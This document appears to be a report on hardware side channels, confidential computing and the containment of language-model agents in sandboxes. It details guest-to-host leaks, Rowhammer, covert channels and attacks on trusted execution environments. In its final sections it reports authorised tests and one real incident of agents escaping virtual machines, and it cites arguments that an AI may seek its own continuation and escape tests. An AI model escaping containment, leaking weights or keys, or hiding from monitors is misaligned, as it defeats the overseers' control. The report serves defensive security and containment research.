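After 2018, manufacturers and kernel developers worked to prevent guests from influencing predictions in the host's kernel. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that these defences did not protect the monitor. Their attack, VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), let a guest read the memory of the QEMU process that served it. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that the attack read 32 bytes a second on AMD's Zen 4 processors. The researchers found and read a disk-encryption key in 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes) on a host with default settings. At 32 bytes a second, reading a key takes a second or two, so they presumably spent most of that time finding it.

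The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* explains that Linux applied its protection for ordinary programs when it switched between processes. But a guest's virtual processor runs inside a QEMU thread, so after a VM exit QEMU can resume without such a switch and use predictions that the guest has influenced. The documentation adds that this matters even if QEMU holds no secrets of its own, because a program inside the guest might use QEMU to attack the guest's kernel.

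The paper's abstract, reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake. Linux's longer list includes some Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake processors, Alder Lake and later ones, and one family from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon.

The fix makes Linux clear the branch predictor after a guest runs and before QEMU resumes. If KVM handles the guest's exit itself and restarts the guest, Linux skips this step. According to the patch's description in Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300*, workloads that switch often between KVM and QEMU slow down the most. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* describes alternatives that may be faster on some generations of its processors. Using vhost for virtual devices should avoid many of the switches.

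According to the security company Kaspersky, earlier research on such attacks assumed that the attacker already had malware on the host, which made little practical sense. An attacker using VMScape needs only a guest virtual machine. In one escape test, an agent tried a hardware leak and found it unreliable, but cloud customers can rent a guest and keep trying for as long as they pay.

### Newer ways around the defences

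Most defences against Spectre v2 keep untrusted programs from influencing the kernel's predictions. *Training Solo*, published in 2025 by the VUSec group in Amsterdam, showed that even perfect separation is not enough, because an attacker can make the kernel's own code produce the misleading predictions. The paper reports reading kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes a second on recent Intel processors. The group also found two hardware flaws that broke the separation and again allowed attacks between guests and from guest to host.

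Other defences clear the predictor before privileged code runs. An attack disclosed in August 2026 exploits the short interval between this clearing and the processor's next use of the predictor. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports that an ordinary user's program read kernel memory with 91.97 per cent accuracy on a machine with all the current Spectre v2 defences turned on. AMD and Intel both confirmed the behaviour. AMD said it would release a patch. Intel did not think a fix was warranted, so the fix that Linux has reportedly added matters more to operators of Intel machines.

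A month later, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) described a similar problem in just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs. When a compiler deletes code and puts new code in the same place, the processor may apply its predictions for the old code to the new code. The Linux kernel uses one of these compilers for seccomp filters, among other things, so a compiler that helps restrict containers also provided a way to leak kernel memory. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports a leak rate of 8 bytes a second on an Intel machine, enough to obtain the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes.

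Newer processor designs are also affected. Many manufacturers use RISC-V, an open instruction set, and some RISC-V chips are too simple to speculate much. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found all the major Spectre variants on three faster chips, the SiFive P550 and the Xuantie C910 and C920. On the C910, they read kernel memory at 338 bytes a second. Software defences written for other processors do not work on RISC-V without changes.

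A manufacturer's list of unaffected processors can also be wrong. AMD had said its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two leaks disclosed in July 2025. In November 2026 it corrected that statement and added a third leak, which may reveal data in a core's first-level cache. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already blocked leaks between guests, and between guests and the host, on its Zen 5 servers. Leaks between programs inside one guest remained possible until the customer acted. Neither company reported any attacks.

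### What the rates mean for keys and model weights

At VMScape's 32 bytes a second, a 4-kilobyte secret takes 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 seconds, or about two minutes. A gigabyte takes 1,000,000,000 ÷ 32 = 31 million seconds, or about a year. The same calculation for other published rates gives a wide range:

| Attack | Boundary crossed | Measured rate | 4 kilobytes | 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workers, 2021 | Between customers' scripts in one process | 120 bits an hour | 11 days | 7,600 years |
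| Cloudflare Workers, later attack | Between customers' scripts in one process | Up to 12 bits a second | 46 minutes | 21 years |
| Branch Target Reuse | From a process to the kernel | 8 bytes a second | 9 minutes | 4 years |
| VMScape | From a guest to QEMU | 32 bytes a second | 2 minutes | 1 year |
| Spectre on the Xuantie C910 | From a process to the kernel | 338 bytes a second | 12 seconds | 34 days |
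| *Training Solo* | From a process to the kernel | Up to 17 kilobytes a second | Under a second | 16 hours |

Only VMScape's rate was measured across a virtual machine's boundary. The figures also exclude the time needed to find the secret, and they apply only if the secret stays in place while the attacker reads it.

The two Cloudflare results come from a service that runs thousands of customers' scripts in the same process, separated only by the JavaScript engine. Schwarzl and Pedersen tested Cloudflare's production servers using scripts they controlled. They made the attack 360 times faster than the 2021 version while keeping its accuracy above 99 per cent. The attack worked even though Cloudflare denies scripts a precise local clock, which supports Lampson's point about noisy signals. Cloudflare has since added defences that block this particular attack.

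An encryption key is usually a few dozen bytes long, so nearly all of these attacks are fast enough to steal one. Model weights are too large to copy this way at the measured rates. Copying a 500-gigabyte model would take about 500 years at VMScape's rate and most of a year at *Training Solo*'s, and the operator would probably restart or patch the machine before it finished. But an attacker who steals the key to an encrypted copy, or a password for the server that stores it, can obtain the weights over an ordinary network connection. Operators who want to protect weights from slow leaks should therefore worry mainly about which keys are present on shared machines.

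### Side channels and covert channels

The attacks in the table use side channels, in which the victim leaks the secret unintentionally and the attacker has to find a way to make it affect something measurable. In a covert channel, the program that holds the secret deliberately sends it to a cooperating receiver outside the sandbox, for example by filling part of a shared cache to send a 1 and leaving that part alone to send a 0.

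Two programs can communicate much more easily if they cooperate, because they can agree on timing, repeat lost bits and add error-correcting codes. In 2017 Clémentine Maurice and colleagues sent data between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud through the processor's cache at more than 45 kilobytes a second without errors. At that rate, sending a gigabyte takes about six hours. Such covert channels also exist in graphics processors.

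Side channels and covert channels call for different precautions. Encryption code can close one side channel by reading the same memory addresses regardless of the key, but careful coding cannot stop a covert channel, because the sending program leaks the data deliberately. A covert channel also needs a receiver on the same hardware, so an operator who cuts a sandbox off from the network but lets strangers' programs share its processor has left a possible route out. If every program on the machine is equally confined, the receiver cannot pass the data on.

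### Rowhammer changes memory

Rowhammer is an attack that alters data in memory chips instead of leaking it. The chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge drains away, so the memory system has to refresh every row, at least every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory used on many graphics cards. Accessing one row rapidly and repeatedly can disturb its neighbours enough to flip some of their bits before the next refresh. A program can thus change memory that no page table allows it to address.

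If the flipped bit is in a page table, the altered entry may point to somebody else's memory. The program might then be able to read and write that memory directly, so a single flip in the right place can be more useful to an attacker than a slow leak.

Researchers discovered Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. Manufacturers added circuits that refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, but later attacks got past them. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that graphics memory is vulnerable too. It reports eight flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000 after 30 hours of testing on each of four memory banks, and none on an A100 or a laptop's RTX 3080.

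NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which stores extra bits with the data. On these cards it can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. This was enough for the few flips found at the time. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then used much more intensive access patterns and found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation models, compared with 16 in the earlier work. The highest rate published for ordinary DDR4 memory is about 550,000.

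At that density, several flips sometimes fall in the same block. With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each made the card unusable until a reset, which Lin and colleagues estimate would cause about five and a half hours of downtime a day on a cloud server. In one case, three flips in a block defeated error correction, and the card treated the corrupted data as repaired. Even after detecting an error, the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds. Starting from an unprivileged program, the researchers gained root on the host with error correction on. With the undetected error, they also did so while an IOMMU was restricting the card's access to the host.

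The researchers did this on a workstation with one user, not from a guest in a cloud. They also found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with GDDR6X or HBM, the type of memory in most large AI accelerators. Still, the results show that error correction is not a dependable boundary on the vulnerable cards. Rowhammer can also harm an AI model without stealing it, as the *GPUHammer* attack did by flipping bits to make a model less accurate.

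Error correction already takes 6.25 per cent of the A6000's memory and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent. Stronger codes would take more memory. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Lin and colleagues expect better protection from memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes neighbouring rows in time to prevent errors, but this requires new hardware.

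### Defences and their costs

Manufacturers and kernel developers limit the leaks described here by clearing or separating the shared parts of the hardware when secrets are at risk. Turning off speculative execution would prevent most of these leaks, but it would make processors far slower. How much clearing and separating slows a workload depends on how often the workload crosses a boundary. A long calculation inside a guest slows only a little, because it causes far fewer crossings than a busy virtual disk.

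These fixes often require changes at more than one layer. AMD says that operators' own Zen 5 servers need both firmware and operating-system updates, and warns that these may reduce performance. On Google's cloud, customers have to install a patched kernel in the guest, then stop and start the virtual machine so that the kernel can detect the processor's protections. Rebooting the guest is not enough. The Hacker News noted that Google had not said how customers could tell when a machine was ready for this, and that Debian's stable kernels still lacked the fix for the new flaw.

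Many processor cores run two threads at once, and the threads share the core's caches and some of its predictors. Clearing them between programs does not protect a victim that is running on the core at the same time as an attacker. Operators can prevent this sharing by turning off the second thread. This halves the number of virtual processors a machine can offer, but reduces the work the machine can do by much less than half, because the two threads were sharing the same circuits.

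Core scheduling is a less drastic option in Linux. The operator labels programs that trust one another, such as the virtual processors of one guest, and the kernel lets programs run on the same core at the same time only if their labels match. If no matching program is ready, one of the core's hardware threads stays idle. This wastes the most capacity on a machine with many small guests, the usual arrangement for agent sandboxes. Core scheduling does not clear what a program leaves behind in the core before another program runs there, so the kernel's other protections are still necessary.

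Encrypting a guest's memory does not close these channels, because the processor must decrypt the data to use it. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors disclosed in 2026, let privileged software recover data from encrypted guests through what remained in the cache. Physical attacks on encrypted memory are also possible.

Renting a whole machine gives the most complete protection against other customers, because the renter shares no cache, predictor or memory chip with them. However, the renter also pays for idle time that other customers' work can't fill. The renter's own programs still share the hardware with one another. An operator who moves an agent's credentials out of its sandbox and into a proxy should therefore run the proxy on a different machine, because code in the sandbox may still be able to obtain the keys if both run on the same one.

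## What does confidential computing protect?

Confidential computing mainly protects a guest from its host, which is the reverse of containing a guest. An ordinary hypervisor can read all of its guests' memory, so anyone who rents a virtual machine has to trust the cloud company's software and administrators. With confidential computing, the processor blocks the hypervisor from reading the guest's memory. The guest can also prove to an outsider what it is running.

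Such a protected environment is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with a TEE, the cloud provider controls the chip, the manufacturer is responsible for its security, and the customer keeps control of the data. The customer still has to trust the manufacturer.

### Enclaves and whole guests

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program. The processor sets aside a region of memory, called an enclave, that only the code inside it can read, so even the operating system has no access. Antipov (2026) points out in *Конец эпохи SGX* that developers have to adapt their programs and choose which parts to protect. That effort is reasonable for a small component that holds keys, but not for thousands of virtual servers.

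Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole guest virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing programs can run unchanged. The drawback is that the trusted computing base grows to include the guest's kernel, so a flaw there can expose the secrets.

On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that it would drop SGX and concentrate on TDX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the forthcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include SGX, and Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Intel had earlier told customers that it had no plans to deprecate SGX on its Xeon processors. Antipov notes that organisations that use enclaves to verify one component will have to redesign their systems, because TDX verifies a whole guest.

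### Encryption and page ownership

TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, encrypt each guest's memory with a key that the host's software cannot obtain. The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. A hypervisor that reads the guest's memory directly gets scrambled data or, under TDX, zeros.

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering. The hypervisor normally controls the nested page table, so it could swap two of the guest's encrypted pages without reading them. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that has an entry for every page of the host's memory. If a guest's physical page 3 is stored in host page 812, the entry for page 812 records which guest owns it and that it holds that guest's page 3. The guest confirms this mapping with an instruction. If the hypervisor later maps the guest's page 3 to a different host page, the processor's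 check fails and the guest's access faults. The processor also blocks the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages.

Intel does much of this work in software. The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot access and maintains the nested page tables for the guest's private memory. The hypervisor must call the module to add or remove a page. Slides from Intel (2024) show ordinary and protected guests running on the same machine, with the hypervisor still responsible for isolating the ordinary guests.

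Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) compare TDX with several other designs, including Arm's. Arm calls its protected guests realms. A small program called the Realm Management Monitor maintains their page tables, and the processor checks a separate table that records whether each page belongs to realms or to ordinary software. Giving each realm its own encryption key is an optional extension.

Under all three designs, a guest still needs the host for its disk and network. The guest marks some memory pages as shared with the host and puts the virtio queues in them. Its drivers must treat the host's replies as hostile, just as QEMU must treat the guest's requests.

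Flaws in these mechanisms expose the guest to its host. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed three flaws in the TDX module that its employees had found. The most severe, CVE-2026-20885, was a faulty authentication check that could let privileged software obtain a guest's data or gain further privileges. The flaws affected fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and Intel fixed them with new firmware.

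*Heracles*, an attack on SEV-SNP by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), exploited the predictable way the processor re-encrypted a guest's pages when the hypervisor had them moved to a new address. The researchers used this to recover encryption keys and passwords. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a guest's encrypted pages from the hypervisor, which makes attacks of this type harder for software on the host.

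### From a measurement to a key

An attestation is a signed statement of what a protected guest contained when it started. Suppose a company keeps an agent's credentials in an encrypted file and wants to release the key only to a proxy image it has approved.

The company first calculates the measurement that the image should produce. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. When the host starts the guest on a TDX machine, the TDX module hashes the initial contents of the guest's memory. The guest's firmware then hashes the kernel and its settings before running them, and adds the results to registers that software can extend but not reset. The host supplied all these files and could have altered them, but any alteration would change the measurement.

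The guest now creates a pair of encryption keys and contacts the company's key server, which replies with a random number. The guest asks the TDX module for a report that contains the measurements and a hash of the random number and the guest's public key. An Intel enclave on the same machine signs the report, turning it into a "quote". A chain of certificates connects the signature to a key specific to that processor, and then to Intel. (This enclave uses SGX, so later Xeons will need either a different way to sign quotes or some remnant of SGX for Intel's own use.)

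The company can check the quote itself or use a verification service such as Intel's. Either way, the checks cover the certificates, the firmware version, the measurements, and whether the guest is running in a debugging mode that would expose its memory. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old quote, and the public key ties the quote to this guest. If every check passes, the server encrypts the file's key with the guest's public key and sends it through the host, which cannot decrypt it.

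SEV-SNP works similarly, except that a security processor on AMD's chip measures the guest and signs the report. On either system, the measurement covers only what the image's designer included. If the guest loads programs from an unmeasured disk, the host can replace those programs without changing the measurement.

The protection also depends on firmware updates. After fixing a flaw, Intel has operators install newly signed components, a process its *Platform Security Guidance* calls TCB recovery. A key server can then withhold keys from machines that still run the old version, but only if its owner has configured it to.

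### Confidential GPUs and Nitro Enclaves

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the guest's main memory isn't enough to protect weights in use. Nvidia's confidential GPUs, beginning with the H100, block the host from accessing the GPU's memory and produce their own attestations. On early systems, the GPU could not read the guest's private pages, so the guest had to encrypt data a second time and copy it into a shared buffer. The GPU then fetched the data and decrypted it.

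TDX Connect removes that detour by letting an approved device use the guest's private memory over an encrypted link. Intel built support into its Xeon 6 processors, and Nvidia planned to support the matching standard on its Blackwell GPUs. The key server should check attestations from both the processor and the GPU and confirm that they are in the same machine.

With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a customer who rents a virtual machine can split off some of its memory and processors to form a second, isolated one. This enclave has no permanent storage, network connection or login, only a local channel to the virtual machine that created it. Amazon's hypervisor keeps the two apart and signs the attestation, and the customer can set Amazon's key service to release a key only to an enclave with an approved measurement. This protects secrets from the customer's own administrators and from an intruder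 in the main virtual machine. Because the hypervisor enforces the boundary, the customer has to trust Amazon, so Nitro Enclaves are a poor choice for someone whose main worry is the cloud provider.

### Attacks through the memory socket

In 2025, three attacks defeated memory encryption using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Memory type | Access and equipment | What it defeated |
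|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard; a device costing under 50 euros | SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Access to the memory and control of the host's software; equipment costing up to about $1,000 | SGX, including its attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Access to the memory and control of the host's kernel; equipment costing under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |

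Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Intel and AMD had released software fixes for an earlier attack by the same team, but these did not stop Battering RAM's device, which behaves normally until it is switched to redirect memory accesses. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this allowed the researchers to corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

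WireTap and TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observe the memory traffic. They work because the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address with the same key always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) traces this weakness to a choice of capacity over protection. SGX on personal computers used stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, and the server version raised that to a terabyte.

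TEE.fail's most damaging result was the theft of the key that certifies attestations, taken from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, the researchers could sign a false attestation for an unprotected guest. They also passed Nvidia's check with an attestation from a GPU in another computer, and ran a language-model service outside any protected environment while its users' checks still passed. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from a guest even though the processor hid encrypted pages from the hypervisor, because that feature doesn't stop someone from observing the memory directly.

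The manufacturers declined to treat these as flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) observes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. That is fair to the manufacturers, but some services adopted the technology so that users would not have to trust the machine's owner. One of them, Phala, responded to WireTap by shutting down its SGX machines and moving entirely to TDX and Nvidia's confidential GPUs. The TEE.fail attack then broke the protections of Phala's software on that newer hardware.

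Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update. In 2026 they described two partial remedies that several services were adopting: verifying that a machine is in a trusted data centre, and accepting attestations only from a list of known processors. Both require some of the trust in the operator that attestation was meant to replace. A claim in April 2026 that a researcher had extracted another SGX key was much narrower in scope. Intel (2026) said the issue affected only its Gemini Lake chips and a refreshed version of them, and TDX was unaffected.

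### Uses for agents

Attestation can prove which sandbox image an operator started, which is useful to a customer who sends private files to someone else's agent service. But an agent may install packages and write programs within minutes of starting, and the original measurement doesn't reflect these changes. An approved image can also contain a flaw, and attestation doesn't protect the agent from prompt injection.

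Releasing credentials to an approved environment works better when that environment is a proxy that runs fixed code. If the environment is the guest where the model's code runs, that code could get the credentials. Even with a proxy, the agent can still misuse its access.

Keeping model weights or user data from the machine's operator is close to the original purpose of confidential computing. The technology offers real protection against a dishonest administrator working remotely or an intruder who has taken over the host's kernel, but much weaker protection against someone who can open the server. A developer who sends encrypted weights to a customer's own data centre faces this problem, since the customer controls the building and the host's software. A forged attestation could cause the key server to release the key to the weights.

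### A hostile guest

Encrypting a guest's memory does not stop that guest from attacking the hypervisor, because the host still has to handle the guest's exits, packets and device requests. Flaws such as PwnEscape or VENOM would be just as dangerous if the attacking guest were encrypted. The host also needs extra code to manage protected guests, which adds to the attack surface.

Encryption can, however, limit what an escaped program can read. If a guest had used the KVM flaw demonstrated at DigitalOcean on a server with SEV-SNP, the private memory of neighbouring guests protected by SEV-SNP should have stayed unreadable. The host's memory and any guests without SEV-SNP would still have been exposed. An operator worried about escapes therefore gains more by encrypting the neighbours than by encrypting the untrusted guest.

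### What the host can no longer inspect

Encrypting the untrusted guest also hides it from the people trying to contain it. The operator of an ordinary virtual machine can scan its memory for malicious programs from outside, where code in the guest cannot interfere, and can save the memory to study after an incident. A confidential guest prevents both. Linux developers raised a version of this problem in 2016, when Intel first submitted SGX support. They asked who would protect the kernel from a malicious enclave.

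The host still controls when the guest runs and can stop it at any time, because none of these systems guarantees that a guest will stay available. It can also monitor how much processor time the guest uses and where the guest's network traffic goes. If the guest encrypts that traffic, the host usually cannot read it unless the operator routes it through a proxy that the guest trusts to decrypt it.

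Putting a monitor inside the guest and including it in the measured image can restore some visibility. An agent with root access could disable an ordinary monitoring program, but SEV-SNP provides privilege levels within the guest that can protect the monitor from the guest kernel. The data's owner must then trust the monitor, and someone has to decide what it may report to the host.

An operator who runs the harness outside the confidential guest also keeps a record of every command the model requests and every result it receives. That record does not cover what a program does after a command starts it. In an ordinary guest, the operator could investigate this by examining the guest's memory.

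## What changes when the program is a language model?

An agent's commands reach the host through the same system calls, virtual devices and shared caches as any other program's. Cloud companies have run strangers' code behind these isolation boundaries for years, so treating agents differently needs some justification. The usual argument is that an agent already runs code inside the sandbox, can change its approach when something fails, and can keep trying for as long as someone pays to run it. A boundary that stopped earlier attackers might therefore not stop an agent. Some parts of this argument are stronger than others.

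### Fixed and adaptive programs

Malware usually relies on code written before it runs. If it carries an attack on one kernel version and runs on a host with another, the attack fails, and the malware can do nothing else unless its author planned for that case. An agent in the same position can read the error message, work out what went wrong and write a new attack.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes this behaviour in an authorised test. An engineer asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of a virtual machine running on KVM and QEMU. The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch. It gave up one route because the host's access controls blocked it and another because it was too unreliable, then studied the source code of the software that confined it. The engineer's main job was to restart the machine when it froze.

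Human intruders also adapt, and malware often gives its owner a remote command line for that purpose, so adaptive attacks predate agents. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual review of break-ins investigated by the security company Mandiant, names two malware families that query language models while running to help them avoid detection. The main difference with agents is that each attack takes less human effort, since a skilled intruder can work on only a few targets at once, while one operator can run thousands of agents.

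An agent can run code from the start, so it also avoids having to break in, as an ordinary intruder must, and risk being detected in the attempt. Cloud companies already face this situation because any customer can rent a virtual machine. It matters more on a developer's laptop or a company's internal servers, where much of the protection exists to keep strangers' code out.

### Repeated attempts

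Suppose there is a probability q that a sandbox has a flaw the agent can reach. If it does, each independent attempt succeeds with probability p. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the overall chance of an escape is

q × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.2, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of success if the flaw exists | Overall chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.2% |
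| 100 | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 13% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 20% |

The overall chance cannot exceed 20 per cent, because in four cases out of five there is no flaw to find. Measures that make a flaw harder to exploit lower p, and they help most when attempts are few. Halving p reduces the risk over 1,000 attempts from about 13 to 8 per cent but makes almost no difference over 10,000, whereas halving q halves the risk in both cases.

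The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from failed attempts. If a flaw exists and p is 0.001, 100 attempts will still find nothing 90 per cent of the time. Marchand and colleagues similarly warn that a model's failure within a given budget in their container tests does not rule out a weakness.

### When the formula misleads

The formula uses a single p, but some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on repeated sampling from language models, averages the formula over problems of different difficulty to account for this. If half of all flaws have p = 0.002 and the agent can never exploit the other half, the average p is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds falls from 63 per cent to 43. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a similar pattern in models' attempts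 at mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased, but the average over all problems fell much more slowly because a few were extremely hard.

At the other extreme, a model may not need repeated attempts. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models the published fixes for 18 flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for programs that would trigger the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview made 50 attempts at each flaw and succeeded every time on seven of them, so a limit on attempts would not have stopped it on those seven.

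Attempts also may not be independent. An agent that keeps notes can learn from each failure, which raises p over time. Copies of the same model may share a blind spot, so that a thousand of them fail in the same way. Marchand and colleagues found that on some tasks, all the successful runs were about equally long, which suggests that those tasks take a minimum amount of work and that one long attempt is better than several short ones. On other tasks, the successful runs varied widely in length, so many short attempts might do better.

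A failed attempt can also leave the agent unable to try again. In the longer runs of the same tests, agents often crashed their own sandbox and could do nothing further. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures.

An operator can cut a series short deliberately. Suppose monitoring catches one failed attempt in ten and the operator then stops the agent for good. Each attempt succeeds with probability p or leads to detection with probability 0.1 × (1 − p), and otherwise the agent tries again. The chance that success comes first is

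p ÷ (p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a monitored agent has about a 1 per cent chance of success, however long it would have continued. Without monitoring, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts at the same flaw succeeds is 63 per cent. Monitoring helps only if the operator stops the agent. A harness that automatically replaces dead containers is convenient for ordinary work, but it lets the attempts continue.

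### Identical sandboxes

Operators usually start all their sandboxes from the same image, on hosts with the same kernel. According to gVisor (2026), Tencent has scaled its sandboxes for training agents into the millions. If one of these sandboxes has a flaw, they all do, so a thousand agents that each try once have the same chance of finding it as one agent that tries a thousand times. An agent that finds a working method could also leave it where other agents will read it.

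Running the same software on every host also has an advantage. Suppose an operator has 100 hosts, each with a 20 per cent chance of a reachable flaw. If the hosts run unrelated software, about 20 will have a flaw, and at least one almost certainly will. If they are identical, there is an 80 per cent chance that none has a flaw and a 20 per cent chance that all do. An operator who cannot tolerate a single escape should therefore prefer identical hosts, which are also easier to patch, while one who could survive losing a few hosts but not all of them should prefer variety.

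Real variety is hard to get. Mixing QEMU with Firecracker leaves both dependent on KVM. Asking language models to write separate versions of a program doesn't guarantee independence either. *SoK*, a review of language models in security research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a benchmark in which three such versions delivered only 43 per cent of the benefit of independent ones.

### Between a fix and its installation

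As with the KVM flaws, attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw before every operator has installed the fix. A host without the fix still has the flaw, so q is 1 for any agent that can reach the flaw.

Xiao and colleagues found that the Firefox fixes they studied had been public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released a version that included them. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour, although it attacked only Firefox's JavaScript engine, not the complete browser. For Windows, they cite a typical managed rollout, which takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Mythos Preview turned eight of 21 Windows fixes into full attacks at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

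*Aftershock* (2026) is closer to a sandbox escape, because it tests whether an untrusted Android app can take over the phone. It used an agent to turn public Linux fixes into attacks on Android, whose kernel derives from Linux. Of 152 candidate flaws, 38 could be reproduced on Android, and the agent produced working exploits for 17. The median time per exploit was 14.3 hours, and the median cost was $321. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins, so a manufacturer that relied on the bulletins would have missed the other 14.

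Operators can have the same trouble with a host, even if they install every available update. When Trail of Bits began its test, the host lacked a published kernel fix. The engineer then installed every update that Debian 12 offered, and the agent turned to flaws whose fixes had not reached Debian's packages, in some cases because nobody had labelled the flaws as security problems. The agent had to look for unknown flaws only after the engineer rebuilt QEMU and its libraries from the latest source.

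Records of real attacks do not yet show that attackers have become faster. Lbath and colleagues examined the US government's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. Among flaws added within 90 days of publication, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Kutscher puts the average time to exploitation in 2025 at minus seven days, so attacks began about a week before the patch. But most of the fall in Mandiant's figure, from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023, came before language models were finding flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues suggest that attackers may not be using the models at scale, or that the catalogue may miss those who are. Neither possibility is very reassuring for someone who runs a capable agent on an unpatched host, because that agent doesn't need to find a target first.

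### Why an agent might try

An agent with the skill to escape may never try. The formula applies only to agents that try to escape, which they could do for several reasons.

An outsider may give the agent a harmful aim through prompt injection, so even a model with no harmful tendencies of its own is a risk if it can be misled.

An agent may also pursue a legitimate task too literally. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a hypothetical AI trained only to get the highest possible score in Super Mario. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number the game can store. If the software that reports the score to the AI can handle larger numbers than that, the AI has a reason to attack the computer that runs the game, even if it has no hostility towards its developers and doesn't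 know they exist.

Marchand and colleagues saw a mild form of this when models found four unintended routes out of their test containers. The researchers had told the models to escape, so the result shows that models look for shortcuts but not that they escape unasked. In July 2026, however, agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their environment through an unknown flaw and attacked other companies' systems.

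Training could also produce an aim that the developers did not intend. Babcock and colleagues argue that many different goals would lead an advanced AI to the same intermediate ones, such as continuing to exist, passing its tests and gaining control of the test environment. Security flaws would help it achieve all of these. They note that the argument doesn't apply to every AI, and they don't estimate how often such aims arise. Even a low rate would matter for a large service. If one run in 100,000 led to an attempt to exploit a flaw, a service with a million runs a day would average ten attempts a day.

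### The containment problem before agents

A developer has to test an AI to find out whether it has such aims, but the test may itself give the AI an opportunity to escape. Babcock and colleagues wrote their 2017 guidelines in response to this problem. They divide containment into seven subproblems: threat modelling, the trade-off between security and usability, the choice of mechanisms, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation (limiting the harm when one part fails).

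The guidelines class virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes as "light" containment, which is practical enough for researchers to adopt but unlikely to hold a superintelligent system. "Heavy" containment might restrict the AI to answering a few yes-or-no questions. Intermediate measures include specialised hardware and constant outside supervision, tested with regular drills. The guidelines predict that developers in a competitive field would reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. Most of today's agents run in light containment by this definition.

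Some of the guidelines' assumptions no longer hold. One was that researchers could hide facts about the container from the AI because they would control everything it learned from. Today's models learn from vast amounts of public text, and Trail of Bits let its agent download source code and research papers during the test.

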